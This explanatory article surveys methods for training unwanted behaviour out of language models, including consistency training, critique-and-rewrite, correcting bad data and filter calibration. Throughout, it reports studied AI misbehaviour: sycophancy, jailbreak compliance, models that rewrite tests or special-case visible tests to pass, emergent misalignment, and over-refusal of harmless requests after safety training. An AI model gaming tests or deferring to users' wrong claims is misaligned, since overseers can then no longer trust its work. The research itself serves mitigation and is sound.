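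Training a model to behave without an instruction as it does with one is also called context distillation. The usual version has the exposure bias that Wang and colleagues describe, because the model learns from steered outputs but has to continue its own unsteered ones in use. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling from the model without the instruction. A copy of the model that sees the instruction then computes the probability of each possible next token at each point in the answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so tokens with a low probability under the copy become less likely. The loss is the divergence $D(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c,x))$, which has the same direction as in reinforcement learning and therefore penalises leftover bad behaviour more heavily than ordinary fine-tuning does.

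In one test of on-policy context distillation, a small Llama model answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly on its own and 66.4% with a system prompt written for the task. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version. The models in these experiments were trained in skills, so the results are only indirect evidence about removing a behaviour. Anthropic has used steering prompts in its work on blackmail by Claude models, but in some coding experiments steering prompts made cheating worse.

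### Borrowing the answer to a clean prompt

Some unwanted behaviour depends on a cue in the prompt. A sycophantic model answers a factual question correctly until the user mentions preferring a wrong answer, and then agrees with the user. A jailbreak similarly wraps a harmful request in text, such as a role-play, that gets the model to answer when it would normally refuse. In both cases the model already gives a good answer without the cue, and consistency training uses that answer as the target for the prompt with the cue.

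Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and saved its answers, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a user remark suggesting one of the options to each question, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer anyway. The dataset had 10,000 of these examples, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

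The user's suggested option in the training examples was picked at random, so it was sometimes correct. If the user had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

The researchers trained the model on only this one kind of bias but tested it on eight others, using question sets that they had not trained on. For most of these biases, the table shows how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer. For the order of options, it shows how often the model's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the two options. The self-training column shows results for a control model, trained on the same kinds of question and answer without any added remark.

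| Bias in the prompt | Before | Plain self-training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained on) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A worked example has a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the answers in examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Outcome of a bet misleads about its value | 34% | 33% | 25% |
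| Model has already given a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight not trained on | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The control matters because training on any fixed dataset changes the model somewhat, and plain self-training accounts for 5 points of the 16-point drop in the average.

The improvement carried over to some biases more than others. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument in the prompt is harder to resist because the model copies its flawed steps, whereas most of the other biases point it to a particular option. Bias from the order of options involves no biasing text that a model could learn to ignore. Training also did not make the model more consistent when the same question was worded differently. Training with 64 paraphrases of the user's remark reduced the biases not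 trained on by 37% relative to their starting level, compared with 20% for a single wording.

Consistency training can also reduce faults that a judge would have trouble seeing. When the researchers checked GPT-3.5's reasoning on difficult questions, 27.2% of its responses to biased prompts argued coherently for the wrong answer that the prompt favoured. A filter might accept many of these because their logic has no obvious errors. Consistency training cut the share to 15.1% without anyone labelling the correct answers.

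### Fresh and stale targets

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared fresh targets, which come from the model about to be trained, with stale targets from an older model. Developers often reuse old datasets because they have already checked them. But an old dataset may reflect outdated rules about what a model should refuse, and may contain worse answers than the new model can write.

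For sycophancy, the stale targets were answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time. This rose to 89.2% with fresh targets and fell to 81.4% with stale ones. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with fresh targets and to 66.4% with stale ones. The four smaller models also did better overall with fresh targets.

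For jailbreaks, the stale targets came from the previous generation of Google's models. Training on fresh targets blocked more attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but training on stale targets blocked more on two Gemma 3 models. In all three cases, the targets that worked better against attacks also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The stale targets for sycophancy came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash and made by a different company, so the sycophancy result may reflect a large gap in ability or a difference in style. Targets only one generation old may do little harm.

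Irpan and colleagues kept a pair in their jailbreak dataset only if the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbroken one, which left a small set of 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. Every example therefore corrected a failure, which avoids the weak signal of randomly sampling a rare behaviour. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

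But all of those targets were refusals, and the model started refusing too much. On a set of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers to fix this, but did not try it. They also chose the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings made both effects milder.

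They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and so lowers the probability of the bad answer directly. This was not an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DPO blocked jailbreaks about as well as consistency training, but the model answered only 63.8% of the harmless requests and resisted wrong suggestions less often than before training.

For the coding model, the clean prompt would be the same task with correct tests. Developers could then use the tests as part of the filter, since an honest program can pass them. They would still need to check that the program does not special-case the tests. Examples produced this way won't include reports of faulty tests, so developers who also want the model to report them need examples from another source.

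The method also depends on the model behaving well without the cue. If the model special-cases tests even when they are correct, consistency training will teach it to special-case everywhere.

### Criticising and rewriting bad answers

Rewriting can produce a good example even if the model never gives a good answer on the first try. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used rewriting to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests.

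In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model what is harmful about its response, and it answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the response, and the new version advises against the hacking. The training example consists of the user's question and the rewritten response, without the critique or the researchers' instructions.

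Bai and colleagues took the instructions from a list of 16 principles, the "constitution", picking one at random each time. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites from all four passes, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They describe no filter on the rewrites, so the quality of the dataset depended on how well the model could revise.

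The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and later ones helped less. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, large models did almost as well, while smaller ones did worse. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

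Bai and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. They had another model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, trained a reward model on those choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. People who chatted with the models and compared their answers judged the resulting model clearly less harmful than the one trained only on rewrites. The rewrite-only model was less harmful than the type of helpful model they had started with, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either.

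This does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. The second stage added almost a million new prompts and a large set of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues did not test whether filtering the rewrites or repeating the supervised stage would have closed the gap. When reinforcement learning went on too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues used the rewrites mainly to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

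*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) applies the idea to toxic language. A model detects toxic passages in its own text, rewrites them, and then trains on the results. The paper reports that this reduced toxicity more than earlier methods did on two standard tests and largely preserved the text's meaning.

### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

Instead of filtering out bad examples, developers could rewrite the answers and keep the prompts in the dataset. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The training data consisted of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

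Epifano picked a random quarter of the bad examples and either left them in, deleted them, or replaced each one with a correct answer to the same question. A second experiment did the same with half of the bad examples. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the corrections, so this was not self-training. After fine-tuning, a judge read each model's answers to 56 open-ended questions and counted how many of the coherent ones were misaligned. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

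| Bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correction did better than deletion at both doses, and the difference was statistically significant each time. It also did better on a second model, Gemma 4, and with bad financial advice in place of bad medical advice.

A model trained after a quarter of the bad examples were corrected was less misaligned than one trained after half of them were deleted (19.5% against 26.3%), even though its training set had a larger share of bad examples (37.5% against one-third). The share of bad data therefore does not explain the difference, and the corrected answers must have had an effect of their own.

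Several comparisons were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with three runs each:

- With 10% of the bad examples changed, correction gave 24.8% and deletion 28.4%, but this could be chance.
- Deleting a quarter of the bad examples may have helped slightly or not at all. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0.
- Rewording 10% of the bad answers without correcting them gave 29.6%, which suggests that new wording alone does not help. A small benefit remains possible.
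- The correct answers that came with the original dataset did about as well as the new corrections, at 25.1% against 24.8%, but a difference of a few points in either direction is possible.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the corrections answer the same questions as the bad examples. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction. This was significantly worse than correction in the first three runs. In three further runs the difference was larger but too variable to be significant.

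These experiments began with a well-behaved model and measured how much damage the bad data did. A further experiment came closer to testing how to remove an existing behaviour. Epifano took the model that gave 28.5% misaligned answers and trained it for another 107 steps on one of three datasets of equal size. Ordinary chat examples reduced the rate to 14.9%, corrected medical answers to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5%. Developers may therefore not need to find the examples that caused the problem. Epifano did not test whether the misalignment would return after more training.

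A smaller experiment studied cheating, which is closer to the coding example. Epifano trained a model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, meaning scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend, again mixed with ordinary examples. The model's hacking score on new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations left the score about the same, but replacing that quarter with honest solutions lowered it by 21.0 points. Epifano had decided in advance to count the effect only if it exceeded 21.3 points, half of the original increase, so by that rule the result is inconclusive too.

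## Choosing and checking the filter

Developers usually still have to sort their candidates, however they produce them. For the coding model, they must decide which of 10,000 programs contain a special case. A person who spends three minutes on each program would need 500 hours, so developers usually automate the sorting and have people check a sample.

### Five kinds of filter

| Filter | Cost per candidate | Typical false rejections | Typical misses |
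|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule or test | Almost nothing | Good answers that happen to match the rule, or have an unexpected format | Any version of the behaviour that the rule's author did not foresee |
| Trained classifier | Very low, once people have labelled examples | Harmless text that resembles the bad examples | Kinds of bad output missing from the labelled examples |
| Reward model | Low, once people have compared answers | Good answers in an unusual style | Faults that raters overlooked or liked |
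| Judge | One call to a language model | Good answers that look suspicious | Subtle cases, and work too complex for the judge |
| Human check | Minutes of paid time | Unfamiliar language or methods | Faults in long or specialised work |

A rule that rejects any program comparing its input with a value from the tests would catch the line that returns "False" for 7. But if 2 appears in the tests, the rule would also reject a correct function that treats 2 separately because it is the only even prime. It would also miss a program that returns "False" whenever the input plus one equals 8.

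A judge can correctly identify both programs, but judges have their own weaknesses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges often did little better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts, and judges that worked on one model's outputs did worse on another's. A judge's good score on another model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that it will work on those of the model being retrained.

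Training can also expose weaknesses in a filter that a fixed test set misses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* cites work on mathematics in which model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but easier to exploit once a model trained against them. Another drawback of reward models is that they score general quality, and in an experiment described later, a preference model was a worse filter than a judge.

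Developers can require candidates to pass two filters. If each filter independently misses 10% of special cases, together they miss only 1%, but their false rejection rates roughly add together. If both filters accept lookup tables, adding the second won't remove any of them.

### Measuring the two error rates

To check the filter, the developers draw 200 of the 10,000 candidates at random and label them by hand, without looking at the filter's verdicts. Suppose they get these counts:

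| Hand label | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special case | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No special case | 152 | 8 | 160 |

The estimated miss rate is 4/40, or 10%, and the false rejection rate is 8/160, or 5%. Both estimates are rough. The miss rate rests on only 40 programs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. The retrained model might therefore special-case from 1.0% to 5.7% of the time, according to the odds formula.

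The filter agrees with the hand labels on 94% of the programs, but overall accuracy is a bad way to judge it. A filter that accepted everything would score 80% here, and 99% if only 1% of the programs special-cased. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate while barely separating good answers from bad ones.

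When the behaviour is rare, measuring the miss rate takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of programs are special cases, a random sample of 200 would include only about two. The developers could ask a model to cheat and label the results, but programs written on request may be more blatant than spontaneous ones and make the filter look better than it is. If they only want to know how much bad data they are about to train on, they can label a random sample of accepted programs. In the table, 4 of the 156 accepted programs, or 2.6%, are special cases.

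Developers often use the same filter to measure how often the model misbehaves, and then its errors bias the answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. If the filter accepts a share $Z$ of the outputs, with miss rate $m$ and false rejection rate $f$, the true rate of bad outputs is

$$b = \frac{1 - f - Z}{1 - f - m}.$$

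Before training, the example filter accepts 78% of programs, and the formula correctly gives $(0.95 - 0.78)/0.85 = 20\%$. After one round with random misses, the filter would reject 7.2% of programs although only 2.6% special-case. The formula recovers the 2.6% only if the error rates are right. If the false rejection rate were 7% instead of 5%, the formula would give 0.2% for the same verdicts. Running the filter on more programs does not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the hand-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then putting the remaining effort into whichever error rate adds more uncertainty.

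### Errors that follow a pattern

The developers should read the four programs that the filter missed, because a 10% miss rate does not show which kinds of program get through. Suppose those four are the only ones of the 40 special-cased programs that use lookup tables. If the filter missed programs at random, the odds against this would be about 91,000 to 1, so four programs are enough to reveal a blind spot for lookup tables.

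The damage from a wrongly accepted pattern depends on what models write alongside it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports that accuracy collapsed when an arithmetic checker accepted any answer containing "python", because the models learned to write imitation code with an invented output. When the checker accepted "Certainly" instead, the models put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly, although their accuracy levelled off early. Further runs with other trigger phrases suggest that a wrongly accepted pattern is most harmful if it is already common and tends to accompany wrong answers.

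False rejections that followed a pattern did less harm to accuracy but had odd effects on style. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models trained with it, one switched to Chinese and the other confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

A single round of filtering can make any output or pattern at most $1/Z$ times as likely, where $Z$ is the fraction of outputs the filter accepts. This limit is 1.28 for the coding model, whose filter accepts 78% of programs, and 5 for a mathematics filter that accepts 20% of answers. Strict filters therefore need more careful checking for blind spots than lenient ones.

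### A dataset that passed its tests

*Countdown-Code* shows how much a few missed cheats can matter later. In its arithmetic game, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model gets a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that any solution passes.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 worked solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering training data this way is common, but here it kept every successful cheat. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats. A hand check of 100 random kept solutions would have had about a 30% chance of missing them all.

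After fine-tuning on this data, the models almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning, with passing the test as the main reward. Several began cheating within 100 steps, and two of the larger models reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. One of these two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated 96% of the time in the final evaluation when it always picked the most likely token, and 85% with ordinary random sampling.

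Reinforcement learning alone does not explain this, since only two of eight models learned to cheat without the fine-tuning stage. The cheats in the data are not a full explanation either, because Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after training on them. In a separate test on three small models, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The models trained with 5% cheats were the slowest to start cheating.

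The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. The researchers used a judge to count cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% originally to 38% after both stages of training. This model had cheated in the arithmetic game by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the trained models often used special-casing, returning memorised answers to the visible tests. The exact shares are uncertain because the judge agreed with human labels on 75–96% of the HumanEval solutions, depending on the model.

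When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing them required an exact check of every solution, which is easy for arithmetic but unavailable for most unwanted behaviour. The experiment also used another model's outputs, so it tests the filter but not self-training.

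### Using a learned score as the filter

With a reward model as the filter, developers often keep the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates. Let $u$ be the percentile of a candidate's score, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ the average true quality of candidates at that percentile. If there are no ties, the average quality of the selected candidates is

$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ selection puts almost all the weight on the very top scores. Suppose the reward model is sensible in general, but the top 1% of its scores all go to special-cased programs. Best-of-10 selection then picks one of these programs 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. A strict cutoff has the same problem. These programs would make up 2% of the data if we kept the top half of the candidates, and all of it if we kept only the top 1%.

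Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect early on. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the smaller models, and scored the winners with the gold model. True quality rose and then fell, following

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

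where $R$ is the improvement over unselected answers, $d$ is the square root of the usual best-of-$n$ divergence formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The decline is slow because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. If quality peaks at $n = 32$, for example, the formula gives 94% of the maximum improvement at $n = 10$, 71% at $n = 1{,}000$, and none at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they did not find an explicit law for the amount of data.

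Random error in the scores cannot by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality is normally distributed and the score adds independent normal noise, expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. The fall must involve another kind of error, such as the reward model consistently overrating some feature.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-$n$ selections has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. A single turning point makes the best $n$ easy to find.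 Developers can score one sample of outputs with a trusted but expensive measure, then compute where quality peaks.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turn for problems with right and wrong answers. Right answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the single highest score in a large sample will probably belong to a wrong one. With normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

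$$n^* = e^{g^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two mean scores and $s$ is the gap between the two standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, $n^*$ is about 7. Reducing the 1.5 to 1.3 raises it to about 260, so a safe $n$ for one reward model says little about another. Yano and colleagues tested highly ranked reward models on mathematics and coding problems and found that wrong answers often did have the more variable scores.

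The losses can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to select answers from a small Llama model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with $n = 512$ candidate answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty for answers unlike the model's typical ones raised accuracy at $n = 512$ to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the harder tasks. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1% on the harder tasks, so adding the reward model lowered accuracy there.

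None of these studies retrained the model on the selected answers. But a developer would use those answers as training data, so a bad choice of $n$ would put the same faults into the dataset.

### Wrong labels in a coding dataset

Even tests written by professional programmers can be poor filters. SWE-Gym is a collection of coding tasks from real software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. People who build such collections usually check only that the original programmer's fix passes the tests and that the old code fails them.

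In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two leading language models to audit these tests. The models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, and an error counted only if the model wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and the test rejected it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. One task's description asked for a warning without giving its wording, but the test required the original programmer's exact sentence. The tests also accepted wrong fixes, which made up at least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed.

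Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves, assuming they are too hard or broken. In the researchers' sample of original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But never-solved tasks give reinforcement learning almost nothing to learn from, so their faulty tests do little harm. Faulty tests do more harm when some answers pass, because training then favours answers that match an arbitrary detail. Rejection sampling would have the same problem, since it would keep only the fixes that match that detail.

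Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training a model with 9 billion weights by reinforcement learning on different sets of 512 tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks it solved on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
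| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests for wrong fixes | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave better results on both benchmarks, although single runs overlapped on each. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not help on average.

The training scores would have led developers to the wrong choice. Training on the set that left out never-solved tasks gave the highest training score, but no better results on new tasks than the original set. The extra tests lowered the training score by about 13 points on the tasks that received them. When Zhang and colleagues applied those tests to fixes from the model trained without them, its score fell by about as much. The two models were therefore behaving almost identically, and the lower training score came from the change in marking.

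A score based on the labels measures agreement with all of them, including the wrong ones. The coding model has the same problem if its filter accepts every lookup table. After one round, the filter would accept about 95% of the new programs, up from 78%, which would look like success. But it would still accept every remaining special-cased program, and the only programs it rejected would be legitimate. Detecting this requires a check that does not share the filter's errors, such as reading a sample of the accepted programs.

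### Losing harmless text and refusing harmless requests

An average false rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of text. Suppose 5% of harmless texts are in a minority dialect, and a toxicity filter rejects 40% of these but only 3% of the others. The overall false rejection rate is just under 5%, but the dialect's share of the harmless text drops from 5% to 3.2% in one round.

Studies of early detoxification methods found this sort of damage. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2, including fine-tuning on comments people had labelled non-toxic. The methods that changed the model's predictions made it worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African-American English or with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Using a classifier to steer the model as it wrote raised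 perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the human labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistook it for toxic language, and much real abuse mentions the groups it targets, so classifiers learned to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that training on filtered text hurt the model's performance more on African-American English than on the other dialect tested. An automatic classifier rated the model's continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic, while human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects. Developers who filter and evaluate with the same classifier could therefore miss the damage, and should measure false rejections separately for each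 group that the filter might treat differently.

Filtering out harmful answers can also make a model refuse too often. Refusals contain nothing harmful for the filter to reject, but it will sometimes reject a helpful answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous. Refusals then make up a larger share of the answers to such questions in the training data, unless a second check removes the unnecessary ones.

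Adding safety examples to a dataset can have the same effect. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 1,000 safety examples, many of them refusals of harmful requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, its answers to harmful prompts averaged 2.37 with no safety examples, 0.64 with 500 random ones and 0.57 with 1,000. As they added more, the model also refused more harmless questions, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

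Choosing better examples reduced the number needed. The harmfulness score was 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm, compared with 1.48 with 150 random safety examples.

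## Repeating the rounds

After one round, the coding model special-cases 2.6% of the time. The developers can sample from it, filter and retrain again, or they could filter the original 10,000 candidates twice before retraining. If training fits the data exactly and the judge's errors vary independently from run to run, the second filter pass lowers the rate to 0.28%. A second round would lower it to the same rate but require another 10,000 samples.

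A full second round can still do more than a second pass. Training does not fit the data exactly in practice, so fresh samples show which special cases the model has kept. The retrained model may also write good programs for some tasks where the first ten attempts all failed, if what it learned on easier tasks carries over. But every round can also damage the model, and the amount of damage depends on which model the developers retrain, which samples they use, what other data they add and when they stop.

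### Continuing or restarting

ReST keeps training the model from the previous round. ReST-EM, the variant in *Beyond Human Data*, restarts from the pretrained model each round and uses the latest model only to write new examples. The paper compared the two methods on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They scored similarly on APPS, the programming problems used for training, but ReST-EM scored substantially higher on HumanEval, which was kept out of training.

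*Llama 2* also describes starting each new version from the base model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes restarting after a stage of reinforcement learning. The model from that stage wrote reasoning and answers, and examples were kept if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning coherent. Queries where the four candidates agreed were favoured. The clean pretrained checkpoint was then trained on the kept examples. The paper argues that reinforcement learning had narrowed the model's range of outputs, and that training the same model further would have kept it narrow. The ReST-EM comparison is better evidence for restarting, though it covers one model and measures skill rather than unwanted behaviour.

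For removing a behaviour, the choice depends on where the behaviour came from. If the coding model learned to special-case during a late stage of reinforcement learning, a checkpoint from before that stage doesn't have the habit, and only the training examples can bring it back. (They can also carry over other traits of the model that wrote them, even when they look harmless.)

If the earlier checkpoint already special-cases, restarting from it loses the progress from previous rounds. In the toy model with one adjustable number, if a round with a perfect filter lowers the rate of special-casing from 20% to 10%, continuing for a second round of the same length would lower it to 6.5%. Restarting would only take it from 20% to 10% again, because both sets of examples contain only good programs. In skills training, a restarted round can still gain because a better model solves harder problems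 and so writes better examples. When the aim is to remove special-casing, later examples are better only if they cover tasks that the earlier ones missed or contain fewer of the filter's mistakes. Otherwise, the developers need to train the restarted model for longer.

### Newest samples or all of them

The Llama 2 team trained each of its first three preference-trained versions using only samples from the version just before. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines, which the team noticed by reading its poems. From then on, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain why the rhyming got worse. One likely reason is that each version started from the base model, so it had few other ways to learn a skill that was scarce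 in the latest samples.

Pooling data from different rounds makes an unwanted behaviour harder to remove, because the older samples contain more of it. In the coding example, the first round's filtered data has 200 special cases among 7,800 programs, and the second round's has about 26 among 9,280. A model that fits the pooled data exactly would special-case 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.28% if it fit only the newest data.

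Filtering the old samples again would also bring the pool down to 0.28%, provided the judge's errors are independent. It wouldn't help if the samples the judge missed all use lookup tables, because the judge would miss them again. A simpler solution is to take old samples only for prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as requests for poems.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, describes another way to protect skills. The team usually sampled from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from whichever model was best at a particular skill. If one model had become worse at rhyming, for example, the poems could be sampled from another.

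Developers also have to decide how many samples to keep per task. The ReST-EM researchers drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, but kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. A cap would also help the coding model with its worst tasks. With 100 samples per task and a perfect filter, a task the model special-cases 20% of the time supplies 80 good programs, while one it special-cases 95% of the time supplies five. Keeping at most ten programs per task reduces the ratio from 16:1 to 2:1.

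### What repeated selection converges to

Repeated selection can also make a model's outputs less varied. Ferbach and colleagues work out where the process ends if each retraining fits the selected outputs exactly. As before, the selector picks one of $n$ candidates with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward that the original model can reach. They prove that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

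$$\frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^r)}{e^{r_*}},$$

where the variance is over the current model's outputs. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs score higher than others. In the limit only outputs with the top reward remain, and they keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. (This assumes that the original model gives such outputs some probability to begin with.)

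With a pass-or-fail reward, a perfect filter reaches this limit in one round, and all the good programs remain. With a graded score, repeated rounds eventually eliminate every program below the top score, including good ones that score slightly lower.

In the earlier example, the model has two good styles of program. If these score 1 and 0.9, special cases score 0, and each selection has many candidates, the shares change as follows.

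| Rounds | First good style | Second good style | Special cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 59% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.0015% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically none |

After five rounds, special-casing is almost gone but the second style is still common. Further rounds mostly reduce variety. But this timing depends on the scores. If the second style had scored 0.2, it would have disappeared nearly as fast as special-casing.

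Ferbach and colleagues tried this with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, used a reward to select 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an airplane, the model eventually generated only airplanes. In a second experiment the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward wasn't designed to favour any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix of objects became more uneven with every round.

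A few rounds of training need not do a language model this much harm. After training with ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model was more likely than the original to solve a mathematics problem at least once in $K$ attempts, for every $K$ tested. If it had lost useful variety, it should have fallen behind the original when given many attempts. The improvement was typically largest for a single attempt, so training did more to make correct answers frequent than to make new problems solvable.

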